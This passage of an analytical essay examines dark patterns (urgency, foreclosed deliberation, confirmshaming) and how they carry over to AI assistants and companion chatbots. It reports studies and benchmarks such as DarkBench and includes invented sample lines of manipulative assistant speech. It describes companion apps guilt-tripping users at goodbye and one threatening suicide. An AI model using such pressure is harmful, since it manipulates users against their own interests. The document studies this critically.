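Both weaknesses disappear if a stated or implied deadline, instead of covertness, is used as a sign that a pattern alters the decision structure. The 15 types then divide evenly. A type counts as depending on information if it is deceptive or hides information at least some of the time.

| Group | Types | Instances found |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the decision structure only | Confirmshaming, trick questions, pressured selling, high-demand messages, forced enrolment | 298 |
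| Depends on false or hidden information only | Sneak into basket, hidden costs, hidden subscriptions, testimonials of uncertain origin, activity notifications | 351 |
| Both | Countdown timers, limited-time messages, low-stock messages, visual interference, hard to cancel | 1,169 |

Keeping covertness, as Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer do, changes the result only slightly. Activity notifications ("35 people added this item to cart") move into the last group, and the split becomes five, four and six.

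The placement of some entries is arguable. Trick questions are in the top row because opting out takes more effort than opting in, but the effort comes from confusing wording, such as a box users must tick to avoid emails. A defender of the content-based definition could fairly argue that trick questions fit it.

The bottom row also needs care, because types that can be deceptive often aren't. Mathur and colleagues identified only 234 of the 1,818 instances as deceptive. That is a minimum, since they could test only some types and had to ignore messages generated by a shop's own servers. Still, a rule that covered only proven falsehoods would have missed most of the collection. Looking only at the decision structure would have missed the hidden fees and the extra items in the basket, which are among the least defensible patterns in the study. In these taxonomies, structure therefore explains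 much of what is wrong with dark patterns, but they don't support a purely structural definition.

The taxonomies also cover the three structural features unevenly. Urgency has its own middle-level entry in the ontology. Foreclosed deliberation has several, including the roach motel, nagging and "creating barriers", which covers designs that make prices hard to compare. Blocked verification is barely covered. Some patterns hide information, but none of the 64 involves discouraging a user from asking somebody independent. Perhaps this is because a shopping page, unlike a chatbot, has no natural way to bring up the customer's bank or family.

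### From screens to conversations

Most of the strategies work in a chat window with little change. The 2019 crawler examined only text, so nearly everything it found was already words. "This offer ends soon" works the same way in a banner and in a chatbot's reply. When a user declines an offer, a chatbot can shame them more precisely than a button can, because it can respond to what they have just said. It can use forced action by refusing to answer until the user gives an email address. Obstruction is possible when users have to go through the chatbot to leave, for example when a company lets customers cancel only by talking to it. Interface interference can't use colour or button size in a chat, but it can still use the order and framing of options.

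The lowest level of the ontology is the hardest to apply to conversation, because it defines patterns by what interface elements look like and when they appear. A countdown timer is easy to recognise on a page, but its equivalent in a conversation might be one mention of a three o'clock deadline followed by several cheerful reminders.

Language models also write the code for interfaces. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to code 1,080 components of online shops, such as shopping carts and cancellation pages. Four interaction designers labelled the results using the ontology of Gray and colleagues and found at least one dark pattern in 55.8 per cent of the components. Instructions to maximise sales and similar business measures raised the share by 15.8 percentage points over a neutral prompt, while instructions to follow good usability principles lowered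 it by only 5.8 points. This is evidence about what a model will build for a business, but the same model might still behave well when it talks to a customer.

### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2025) was the first benchmark to test for dark patterns in the conversations themselves. The researchers wrote prompts by hand to elicit six kinds of behaviour, had language models generate more in the same style, and kept 660 after review. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three LLM judges (language models instructed to label other models' output) then marked each of the 9,240 replies for all six behaviours.

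| Category | What counts | What it concerns | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | Content | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user | Self-presentation | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing potentially harmful material | Content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Indicating that the chatbot is a person | Self-presentation | 35% |
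| Brand bias | Making the developer's own products seem better | Content | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | Content | 13% |

The overall average was 48 per cent. Of the 14 models tested, all of which are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B shared the highest, at 61 per cent.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour. They also depend heavily on which model judges the replies. The published averages match those the paper's appendix gives for GPT-4o alone. By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels the overall average is 43 per cent, and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's it is 32 per cent. The rate for sneaking is 79 per cent with the strictest judge and 49 per cent with the most lenient. Kran and colleagues also had three people label 1,680 of the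 replies. The judges agreed almost perfectly with these human labellers on harmful generation. On sneaking, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.42 and 0.56. The ranking depends less on the judge than the rates do, at least at the bottom, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks lowest whichever model judges.

None of the six categories directly measures the decision structure. User retention comes nearest, but its prompts come from users who ask for company. In one, the user asks whether the model could talk to them every day, and Llama 3 70B replies that it would be delighted. That may be a bad answer, and it may encourage dependence, but the user wasn't trying to leave. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a model obstructs users who try to leave or makes them feel guilty for logging off.

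"Sneaking" also means something different when applied to language models instead of interfaces. The ontology uses it for hidden costs and disguised adverts, but DarkBench counts a model as sneaking if it softens an opinion while correcting the user's grammar. That is a fault in the text and may not influence the user's choices. Harmful generation is even further from manipulation, because the user asks for the harmful material and gets it.

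Kran and colleagues compared their categories with the 16 patterns on Brignull's updated list and judged that they covered four, partly covered three and left out nine. The nine they deliberately left out include fake urgency, fake scarcity, confirmshaming, forced action and "hard to cancel". They reasoned that language models generally don't use countdowns or limited-time offers, that chatbots rarely use confirmshaming, and that the surrounding app handles cancellation. This was a reasonable guess about general-purpose chatbots answering single questions, but it is much less safe for an assistant that a bank or a shop has instructed to sell something. Kran and colleagues also suggest that confirmshaming may be common in models built to push subscriptions. A benchmark that leaves out urgency can't test their guess about it, but the later benchmark *CogManip* does score urgency.

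The assistant in case B could therefore pass DarkBench, unless it was promoting its own developer's product or a judge rated the advice harmful. The flatterer (case D) would do worse, since weeks of warm praise could easily count as fostering friendship, although DarkBench would assess only one reply at a time. A structural test finds the reverse. DarkBench's categories cover some of the slow, pleasant influence that the three structural features miss.

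### Lists without a principle

Sceptics outside computer science have dismissed research on dark patterns as hand-wringing about ordinary aggressive marketing, and inconsistent definitions have made this easier. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer compared 19 definitions. Some require deception, others treat it as one possibility among several, and ten don't mention any benefit to the company or harm to the user. Several don't fit their own examples. The 2018 paper by Gray and co-authors defined dark patterns as deceptive, yet its list included nagging, which is done openly. *Theorizing Deception*, a 2024 review of theory in this field, observes that a framework of descriptive categories doesn't offer an explanation.

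Without a principle for sorting dark patterns, taxonomies can put the same pattern in different categories. Mathur and colleagues put low-stock messages under scarcity and activity notifications under social proof, while the ontology puts low-stock messages under social proof and activity messages under urgency. Lewis and Vassileva complain of an "endless cycle of splitting and joining". Their own remedy was to map the patterns as a network and use software to find the clusters, but the number of clusters often changed between runs.

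They defend lists because people can use them. They want something like the international system of hazard labels for chemicals, which would let a regulator restrict a pattern and a customer recognise it. An annotator will struggle to decide whether a reply "undermines autonomy", but probably not whether it sets a deadline.

How well this works in practice depends on how detailed the list is. Two researchers on Mathur and colleagues' team independently examined 200 clusters of text from shopping sites and reached a kappa of 0.74, which is good agreement. Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025), in *Playful but Persuasive*, applied the ontology to 20 popular children's games. The top two levels worked, but they couldn't assign the low-level patterns reliably, so they dropped that level. This is a problem for the ontology, because the low-level patterns are supposed to be easy to detect. Li, Wang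 and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, extended the list to 68 types and found that eight automated detection tools could together recognise only 31.

A list also always lags behind new designs. Chen and colleagues had to add a pattern they called "no way back", for designs such as a shopping cart from which customers can't remove anything. They could do this easily because they had a general idea of obstruction and could see that the cart was a case of it. Somebody with only the list of low-level patterns would have had no reason to object to the cart. So a usable list seems to need a principle, at least for deciding what to add.

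Several of the same works contain candidates. Lewis and Vassileva hold that announcing a limited offer to make people panic is manipulative, even if the offer is limited. This criterion would cover case B without requiring a false statement, but only if the assistant means to cause panic, which brings back the problem of intent.

The ontology's middle-level template suggests testing for subverted expectations instead. People expect an adviser to let them check the advice, so "don't ring the bank" subverts an expectation. Somebody with a sounding carbon monoxide alarm (case C) expects to be told to get out, so that instruction doesn't. But expectations adapt. Once every shop has a countdown timer, a timer no longer surprises anyone, so by this test it would stop being a dark pattern just as it became universal.

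*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) avoids this by comparing a design with a standard version of the same function. A design is dark if it lacks something the standard version includes and the difference benefits the company at the user's expense. The standard subscription, for example, includes a way to cancel, no matter how many companies leave it out. The test doesn't depend on whether the company's statements are true. But it requires harm to the user, so it wouldn't classify case B as dark if the transfer turned out to be a good decision. Someone also has to write the standard down, which is fairly easy for a subscription or a shopping cart. For a conversation about someone's savings, the standard would have to specify how long the assistant must let the customer think and whom it must never discourage them from calling.

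## Urgency: how a deadline changes a decision

Someone who gets an offer with no deadline can think about it, look for something better, and come back if the search fails. A deadline makes waiting and searching worth less, even though searching is as easy as before, because someone who finds nothing better can't return to the original offer once it has expired.

Suppose a shop sells an item for 100. Looking elsewhere costs the buyer 2 in time and fares, and gives an even chance of finding the same item for 80.

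| What the shop says | Is it true? | Cost of buying now | Average cost of searching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price will stay at 100 | Yes | 100 | 2 + ½ × 80 + ½ × 100 = 92 |
| The price will rise to 120 | Yes | 100 | 2 + ½ × 80 + ½ × 120 = 102 |
| The price will rise to 120 | No | 100 | 92, though the buyer believes it is 102 |

If the offer stays open, the buyer should search. If the price really will rise, the buyer should buy now. If the shop is lying about the rise, a buyer who believes the lie also buys now and loses 8 on average compared with searching.

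The true deadline leaves the buyer just as badly off, since they pay 100 when they could have expected to pay 92 under an open offer. But they can't do any better by ignoring it. If a buyer suspects a bluff and puts the chance that the rise is real at *q*, searching costs 92 + 10*q* on average, so they should give in only if *q* is more than 0.8.

### Why sellers set deadlines

Economists use the term "exploding offer" for an offer that disappears unless the buyer accepts it at once. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) models exploding offers and a milder version, the "buy-now" discount, where a customer who leaves and returns has to pay more.

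In this model, a buyer knows what the seller's product is worth to them but not what else is available. Let *x* be the buyer's surplus from the seller's deal (its value to them minus the price) and *v* the uncertain surplus from the alternative. The expected gain from searching is S(*x*) = E[max(*v*, *x*)] − *x*, and the buyer searches if this is more than the cost of searching, *s*. If returning customers pay an extra τ, their surplus from the seller's deal falls to *x* − τ, and the buyer searches only if S(*x* − τ) is more than *s* + τ. So for a given later price, a buy-now discount has the same effect on demand as an equal increase in the cost of searching.

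In the shop example, with a later price of 120, searching gives an even chance of saving 40, which is worth 20 on average. But searching now costs 22, the original 2 plus the lost discount of 20, so the buyer stays and pays 100.

Armstrong and Zhou show that a buy-now discount is more profitable than an open offer under fairly mild assumptions about demand, while exploding offers are more profitable in a narrower range of conditions. In their numerical example, 20 per cent of the seller's customers buy without searching when the offer stays open, compared with about 70 per cent under the most profitable buy-now discount. Customers who come back later pay about 43 per cent more. The discount raises the seller's profit by about 13 per cent and leaves buyers about 2 per cent worse off. With an exploding offer, every customer buys without searching and buyers are about 6 per cent worse off, but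 in this example the seller earns no more than with an open offer.

The buyers in this model are fully rational and nobody lies to them. Deadlines can therefore harm people without deceiving them or impairing their reasoning. When two sellers both discourage search, the model with linear demand predicts higher prices and products that suit buyers less well, and the sellers are usually worse off too.

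A threatened price rise can also happen without anyone planning it. A customer who returns has shown that they found nothing better, which gives the seller a reason to charge them more.

### True and false deadlines have the same structure

Before deciding, a buyer who believes a false deadline is in the same position as a buyer who hears a true one. Both have the same options, the same time and the same expected loss from leaving. A purely structural definition therefore has to treat the two cases alike. Counting both as manipulation would include a shop that truthfully announces the last day of a sale, and a friend who mentions that the last train leaves at ten. Counting neither would exclude the fake countdown timer, one of the clearest examples of a dark pattern.

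A structural definition has to describe the decision as the speaker presents it to the user. If it used the conditions that really apply, a fake timer would not count as imposing urgency, because the offer stays open after the timer runs out. Only an honest timer would count.

A defender of the content-based definition can say that the fake timer is a lie and the honest one is a hard bargain. That is correct, but it leaves out the 8 that the buyer loses to a true deadline when the seller could have kept the offer open. There is real disagreement about whether that loss is manipulation or just unfavourable terms. Shops don't generally owe their customers time to visit competitors, but an assistant that people trust for advice might owe them more.

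A helpful assistant still has to mention real deadlines. If the price really will rise to 120 and the assistant doesn't say so, the user will search at an average cost of 102 when they could have paid 100. A rule against all urgency would therefore sometimes require the assistant to withhold useful information.

### How many countdown timers are false

Mathur and colleagues found 393 countdown timers in their crawl of shopping sites, and 157 of them, on 140 sites, were deceptive. Their crawler returned every four hours for five days, and they joined the screenshots of each timer into a video to see what happened when it ran out. They called a timer deceptive if the same offer was still valid after the timer restarted or expired. One example was a 60-minute countdown on the clothing site JustFab, where the offer remained available after the hour was up.

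Some of the remaining timers may also have been false, because a timer with more than five days left couldn't fail either test. Mathur and colleagues also found 88 messages that gave no date for the end of a sale, only "soon" or a similar phrase. Such messages are almost impossible to prove false.

False timers are easy to make. Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 15* shows the settings page of Hurrify, an add-on for online shops that by default restarts a campaign when its timer ends. Regulators have begun to act on such practices. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CCS enforcement action against dark patterns* describes a Singapore case involving three online retailers.

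Even a timer that restarts may be honest. In *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?*, Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024) describe a site with a half-price offer and a six-minute countdown that restarts whenever the user revisits the page. They call the countdown deceptive, but add in a footnote that it might have been reserving one of a limited number of places for six minutes.

Yada and colleagues also trained language models to recognise dark patterns from text alone, using 1,178 messages based on Mathur and colleagues' collection and an equal number of ordinary ones. The best model was right 97 per cent of the time, and words such as "limited" and "expire" influenced its classifications. The model can detect that a message sets a deadline, but it can't determine whether the deadline is real. Mathur and colleagues investigated that through repeated visits over five days. An evaluator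 who scores an AI model's replies for false urgency has the same problem, because the transcript shows only that the model mentioned a deadline.

### Experiments on deadlines and buying

Koh and Seah (2023), in *Unintended consumption*, tested four kinds of message on 195 adults aged 19 to 53: low-stock messages, reports of other customers' activity, countdown timers, and limited-time messages. Participants were significantly more likely to choose products that carried one of these. Limited-time messages worked significantly better than the other three, and older participants tended to be more susceptible. If a vague "ending soon" is more persuasive than a countdown timer, then the more persuasive message is also harder for fact-checkers to disprove. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (2022) also reports that, in two experiments with hypothetical purchases, the dark patterns it tested increased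 people's impulse to buy.

These results show that such messages change what people choose, but not that they make people reason badly. In the shop example, a rational buyer switches from searching to buying as soon as they believe the price will rise. A deadline both closes off alternatives and leaves less time to think, and an experiment has to separate these two effects.

Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019), in *Take it or leave it*, varied how long people had to consider an expiring offer. The 209 participants, mostly students, each completed 30 shopping tasks on a computer. In each task, six cards turned over one at a time to reveal prices, and participants kept whatever they didn't spend from a small budget. Most prices stayed available until the end. In half the tasks, one of the first three cards carried an offer that disappeared after either 4 or 12 seconds, when the next card turned over.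 Both versions closed off the same alternatives, but the 12-second version gave participants three times as long to think.

Sugden and colleagues expected the tighter limit to make people accept more of the disappearing offers, but they accepted fewer. When accepting and searching on were worth the same on average, the estimated acceptance rate was 55 per cent with a 4-second limit and 69 per cent with a 12-second limit. The pattern of response times suggested that few participants had meant to accept but missed the deadline. Fear of regret didn't explain why people accepted either, since those who would never see the prices they had missed were no more likely to take the offer.

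Caution did matter, as participants tended to prefer a certain price to an uncertain search, even for very small sums. In a statement from the University of East Anglia, Sugden concluded that time-limited offers benefit firms mainly by stopping customers from comparing prices, not by making customers less rational under time pressure.

If that is right, much of what people call urgency serves to prevent them from comparing options. A definition based only on time pressure, and not on whether the person could return to the offer later, would miss how most of these offers work.

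But the experiment left out much of what happens in a sales conversation. The tasks were simple and repetitive, participants earned about £10 in total, and no salesperson was waiting for an answer. Sugden and colleagues distinguish an objective time limit from the anxiety it can cause, and they studied only the time limit. They note that in face-to-face and telephone selling, the norms of conversation add to the pressure to reply quickly. A chatbot's "Shall I go ahead?" might add similar pressure.

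Other experiments give mixed results. Sugden and colleagues describe one by Huck and Wallace in which buyers facing a time-limited offer searched too little, though many seemed not to realise that the first shop's next price might be lower. Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang (2018), in *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets*, found that sellers were reluctant to use exploding offers even where these would have maximised their profits. Buyers turned down offers they would have done better to accept, and those who scored worse on a test of reflective thinking did so more often. Brown and colleagues suggest that a person under time pressure may simply walk away from the offer. In that case the deadline impairs the buyer's judgement, but the seller loses a sale.

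False deadlines seem to work too, though less well than binding ones. In *Commitment and cheap talk in search deterrence* (Pan and Zhao, 2023), participants playing sellers could announce that an offer would expire without having to keep their word. These announcements significantly affected whether buyers searched, although in theory buyers should ignore them, because a seller whose customer comes back would rather make the sale than refuse it. Most sellers bluffed about expiry, and Pan and Zhao explain the results by supposing that some buyers naively believe the announcements. A buyer in the shop example who puts the chance of a real price rise at 90 per cent, when most such claims are bluffs, makes the same mistake.

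How tight a deadline is also depends on what the person needs to do before it. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses several measures of time pressure. The one that best fitted data from 197 participants divides the shortfall in time by the total time the task needs. If reading the terms of a savings account and ringing the bank takes 40 minutes, a ten-minute deadline leaves the user 30 minutes short, which gives a time pressure of 30/40, or 0.75.

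### Genuine emergencies

The carbon monoxide alarm (case C) is more urgent than anything in the experiments. "Leave the house now" gives the user almost no time, and investigating the alarm properly could take an hour. The instruction is still good advice, because the gas makes waiting dangerous whatever the assistant says. The user should leave even if the alarm is probably faulty, because they would lose only a few minutes if it is, and staying could be fatal if it isn't.

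A definition that treats urgency as sufficient for manipulation therefore classifies some of the most useful things an assistant can say as manipulative. If the test is instead whether the urgent claim is true, the alarm no longer counts as manipulation, but neither does the ten-minute transfer (case B).

Keeping urgency in the definition but exempting emergencies would either excuse some manipulation or require fact-checking, because people who want to hurry someone often claim that there is an emergency. A bank's fraud department might tell a customer to freeze a card immediately, and a criminal posing as the fraud department might tell the same customer to move their money immediately because the account is under attack. Exempting anything that sounds like an emergency would excuse both. If the exemption covered only real emergencies, it would excuse only the bank, but someone would first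 have to establish whether the account was under attack, which is the kind of fact-checking that a structural definition was supposed to avoid.

### Possible repairs

One repair is to check whether the deadline has a source outside the speaker. The carbon monoxide alarm passes because the deadline depends on how quickly the gas poisons people, while a shop's timer fails because the shop chooses when it ends. This test works for the alarm and for most false timers, but it wrongly clears the ten-minute transfer. Another bank set the three o'clock deadline, but the assistant could have known about the offer since breakfast and waited until ten to three to mention it.

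Sellers also know that people accept a deadline more readily when it comes from an external source, so they invent such a source. Armstrong and Zhou recount how a vacuum cleaner company trained its sales staff to say that company policy prevented them from visiting a family twice. When a shop runs an assistant on its own website, it isn't clear whether the shop's deadline comes from outside the speaker. Some deadlines that speakers set themselves are also innocent, as when someone selling a bicycle wants an answer before the next buyer arrives.

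Another repair is to object only to deadlines that the user can't check. This would cover the "ending soon" messages and most countdown timers, because a shopper can't spend five days watching one. It would also encourage assistants to say where a deadline comes from. But it would wrongly object to warnings in the worst emergencies, when trying to check is itself dangerous. The rule could permit the alarm by counting checks made afterwards, such as calling the emergency services from outside the house, but a later check wouldn't help somebody who has already sent money to a fraudster. Checking also establishes only that a deadline is true, and the shop example shows that a true deadline can cost the buyer as much as a false one.

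A more promising test is whether the user can undo the hurried action. If the shop offers free returns, the buyer can take the item home at 100, spend 2 on searching, and return it if they find one at 80, for an average cost of 92. Free returns remove all the harm the deadline did, whether the deadline was true or false. The test also distinguishes the alarm from the ten-minute transfer.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) sets out a test of AI agents that shop for people, starting with a returnable item and no urgency and then changing one factor at a time. An evaluator of chatbots could use the same method to test the effect of reversibility separately from urgency, by keeping the deadline fixed, varying whether the user can reverse the action, and checking whether the model still presses them to act.

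Reversibility fails as a test in emergencies that require drastic action. A surgeon may need a decision within minutes about an amputation, which can't be undone. Missing a deadline can be irreversible too, so it is better to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from waiting wrongly. In case B, suppose the new account pays half a percentage point more on savings of £10,000. Missing the deadline costs the user £50 a year, while moving the money to the wrong place could cost them far more. For the alarm and the amputation, the harm from waiting is much greater. This comparison separates the cases well, but it relies on facts about gas, surgery and bank accounts that may not appear in the conversation.

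The last candidate test is whose interest the hurry serves. It fits people's ordinary suspicion of sales tactics. In an online experiment with 202 people, listed by Deceptive Patterns, participants associated limited-time and limited-quantity messages with a lack of benevolence, although such messages can reflect real shortages. Under this test, the alarm is not manipulative because it benefits the user, while a fake timer is manipulative because it benefits the shop.

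Judging pressure by whose interest it serves is difficult when both sides benefit or neither does. The hurry in case B might serve the user well, if the new account is better, and also earn the assistant's operator a commission. In Armstrong and Zhou's numerical example, the exploding offer harms buyers without raising the seller's profit, so a test that looked for a benefit to the seller would not flag it. People can also be wrong about whose interest they are serving. The father who frightened his daughter out of going to New York believed he was protecting her. A language model may have no interest of its own, so a reviewer would have to look for the operator's interest in contracts and commission rates, which the transcript doesn't contain.

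## Foreclosed deliberation: making it hard to refuse, postpone or leave

A deadline penalises waiting. Someone who wants a quick yes can also make waiting difficult without setting a deadline, for instance by never mentioning that the other person could decide next week. The last column of this table contains invented lines for an assistant that sells savings accounts.

| Method | On a screen | In a conversation |
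|---|---|---|
| No option to decide later | A form that the user can't save and must finish before the site will continue | "I just need a yes or no on this before I can answer your other question." |
| Two options presented as the only ones | Buttons for the monthly plan and the yearly plan, with no button for neither | "So, shall I open the fixed-rate account or the easy-access one?" |
| Repeated requests after a refusal | A prompt that offers "Not now" but never "No", and returns every few days | "I know you said no earlier, but have you thought any more about switching?" |
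| Guilt attached to declining | A button reading "No thanks, I don't care about my future" | "Oh. I spent a long time finding you that rate." |
| Extra steps to leave | Four pages of offers before the cancel button | "Before I close your account, could you tell me where we let you down?" |

Omitting an option works better on a form with fixed buttons than in a chat, where a user can always type "neither" or "ask me on Friday" if they think of it. Manipulative omission is also harder to define in conversation, because nearly every question leaves out some options, and a waiter who asks "tea or coffee?" isn't manipulating anyone.

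Nagging exploits the fact that a refusal often lasts only until the next request, while an acceptance is final. Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of giving in each time, through tiredness or a slip. Ten requests then succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, although the user's opinion of the product hasn't changed. (Real users may get crosser and less likely to agree each time, so the true figure could be lower.)

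Guilt makes refusing feel worse without making the offer any better. A chatbot can appear hurt by a refusal, rather than just insulting the user as a shaming button does. Extra steps, which the dark-pattern ontology calls obstruction, are also harder to skip in conversation, because ignoring a question feels ruder than skipping a page.

### Mild and aggressive pressure on a screen

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested several of these methods together. Almost 2,000 American adults filled in a privacy survey and then received an offer of identity-theft protection, free at first and then for a monthly fee. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake. The researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards.

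The control group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3 per cent accepted. In the mild condition, the first screen offered only "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". To decline, people had to choose "Other options", state that they didn't want to protect their data, and then give a reason. Acceptance rose to 25.8 per cent. In the aggressive condition, people who still refused also had to wait through pages of information about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure. Acceptance in that condition was 41.9 per cent, about four times the control rate.

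Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns. The aggressive ones made people angry, but the mild ones more than doubled sales without a comparable backlash, so a company that only counted complaints would find little wrong with them. Once dark patterns were in use, charging more for the service made no real difference to sign-ups.

These acceptance rates don't show what foreclosed deliberation does alone, because they also reflect the confusing question, which is a trick of wording. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the methods separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and loaded language worked moderately well. Urging people to act now didn't increase purchases, which conflicts with Koh and Seah's results on limited-time offers.

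A smaller study suggests that people handle open pressure on a web page fairly well. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted nine types of dark pattern into real consumer websites and gave tasks to 29 people and five AI agents. Both groups avoided confirmshaming and forced action more than 85 per cent of the time, but avoided trick wording, hidden information and preselected options less than half the time. This gives the content-based view some support, since two of the three types that usually worked depend on confusing or missing information. Preselection doesn't, because it can be clear what a ticked box does. Guo and colleagues left out nagging because it has no definable structure on the screen, so their results don't show how well people withstand repeated requests.

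### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. They are useful for studying foreclosed deliberation because a user who says goodbye has clearly stated that they want to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed companion apps' replies to 1,200 farewells, 200 from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59 per cent of those from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline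 average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then told them to send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the tactics, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

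| Jessie's reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
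| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

Every tactic kept people significantly longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's most quoted result, a fourteenfold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line. The increase is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The same line kept people in the chat with Jessie for about another 80 seconds.

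Participants also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave. But most of those who kept typing seem to have meant their goodbye. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75 per cent of participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent replied politely, 31 per cent were curious and 15 per cent reacted with discomfort or annoyance. When Jessie asked one participant "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant answered that it had been "more than enough".

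In the statistical analysis, curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger explained some of the extra messages that every tactic produced, as people wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of these effects. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out line was just as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity but did not change enjoyment.

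In the final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated it on 100-point scales. Their average intention to stop using such an app was 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after the fear-of-missing-out line, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the restraint line. People rated the fear-of-missing-out line as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company, so the most effective tactic was also among the least damaging to the company.

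### How the definitions treat these replies

A test of truth would catch tactics such as "I need you!", which is false if a chatbot has no needs, and a test of tone would catch "No, you're not going". Neither would catch "I want to say one more thing", which is polite, and true if the chatbot has something else to say.

The structural definition has trouble with that line too, because people say similar things for good reasons. An assistant might say "Before you go, your parking runs out at six." The user then has the information and can leave, whereas with Jessie's line they have to stay to get it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, includes a suitable criterion in its LLM judge's instructions: deliberately withholding information the assistant could give at once. A reviewer can apply it from the transcript without deciding whether anything was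 false.

The same instructions count "I'm always here for you" and "Come back anytime" as engagement hooks. Those phrases may encourage dependence, but they don't make leaving harder, so a score based on the whole list would measure more than foreclosed deliberation. "You're leaving already?" is a borderline case, because many hosts say it to departing guests without meaning anything by it, and in the final experiment it hardly increased people's wish to quit the app.

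### Longer relationships

Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. Some of the relationships had lasted more than a year, whereas Jessie's users had known it for 15 minutes. Participants described companions that ended each message with another question. One participant had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

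In the worst case, a woman tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. Another user had created the character, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so it isn't clear that the company wanted this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues likewise can't say whether the replies in their audit came from developers' instructions, training or something else. A structural definition can classify the threat without establishing where it came from. But a study of sixteen volunteers can't show how common such behaviour is, especially as the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their companions.

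Testing only one reply can also miss problems that develop later. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, had ten models play companions while another model played a user and tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The average failure rate was 9.8 per cent in one-turn conversations and 28.1 per cent in seven-turn ones. Coercively preventing the user from leaving is one of their 135 test points, but the published rates combine it with other harms, such as hate speech, so they don't show whether companions become more likely to do this as conversations go on.

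Chatbots may also prolong conversations before the user tries to leave. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation tended to last more than twice as long when a message from the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people enjoying a romance would presumably have stayed anyway.

### Why staying in a conversation counts as an action

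A user who says "I'm going to head off" and then stays because of the chatbot's reply has changed what they do, which is enough to make staying a pressured action. It belongs in the same category as emptying a savings account, even if the user stays only eighty seconds and it costs them no money. The company can gain from the extra time. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising at the time of the audit, and every app except Flourish sold premium features. Staying also gives the chatbot time to ask for something else, such as personal information or a subscription.

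Staying in a conversation for one extra minute is trivial, but an extra minute at every goodbye, late at night, may matter for someone who keeps an AI companion open all day.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains how leaving an AI companion can become hard even when it costs no money. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they want to look after anyone who seems to be suffering. A companion that acts distressed at a goodbye appeals to both motives, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need them. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". One prediction is that guilt appeals will keep people from leaving for longer as their attachment grows.

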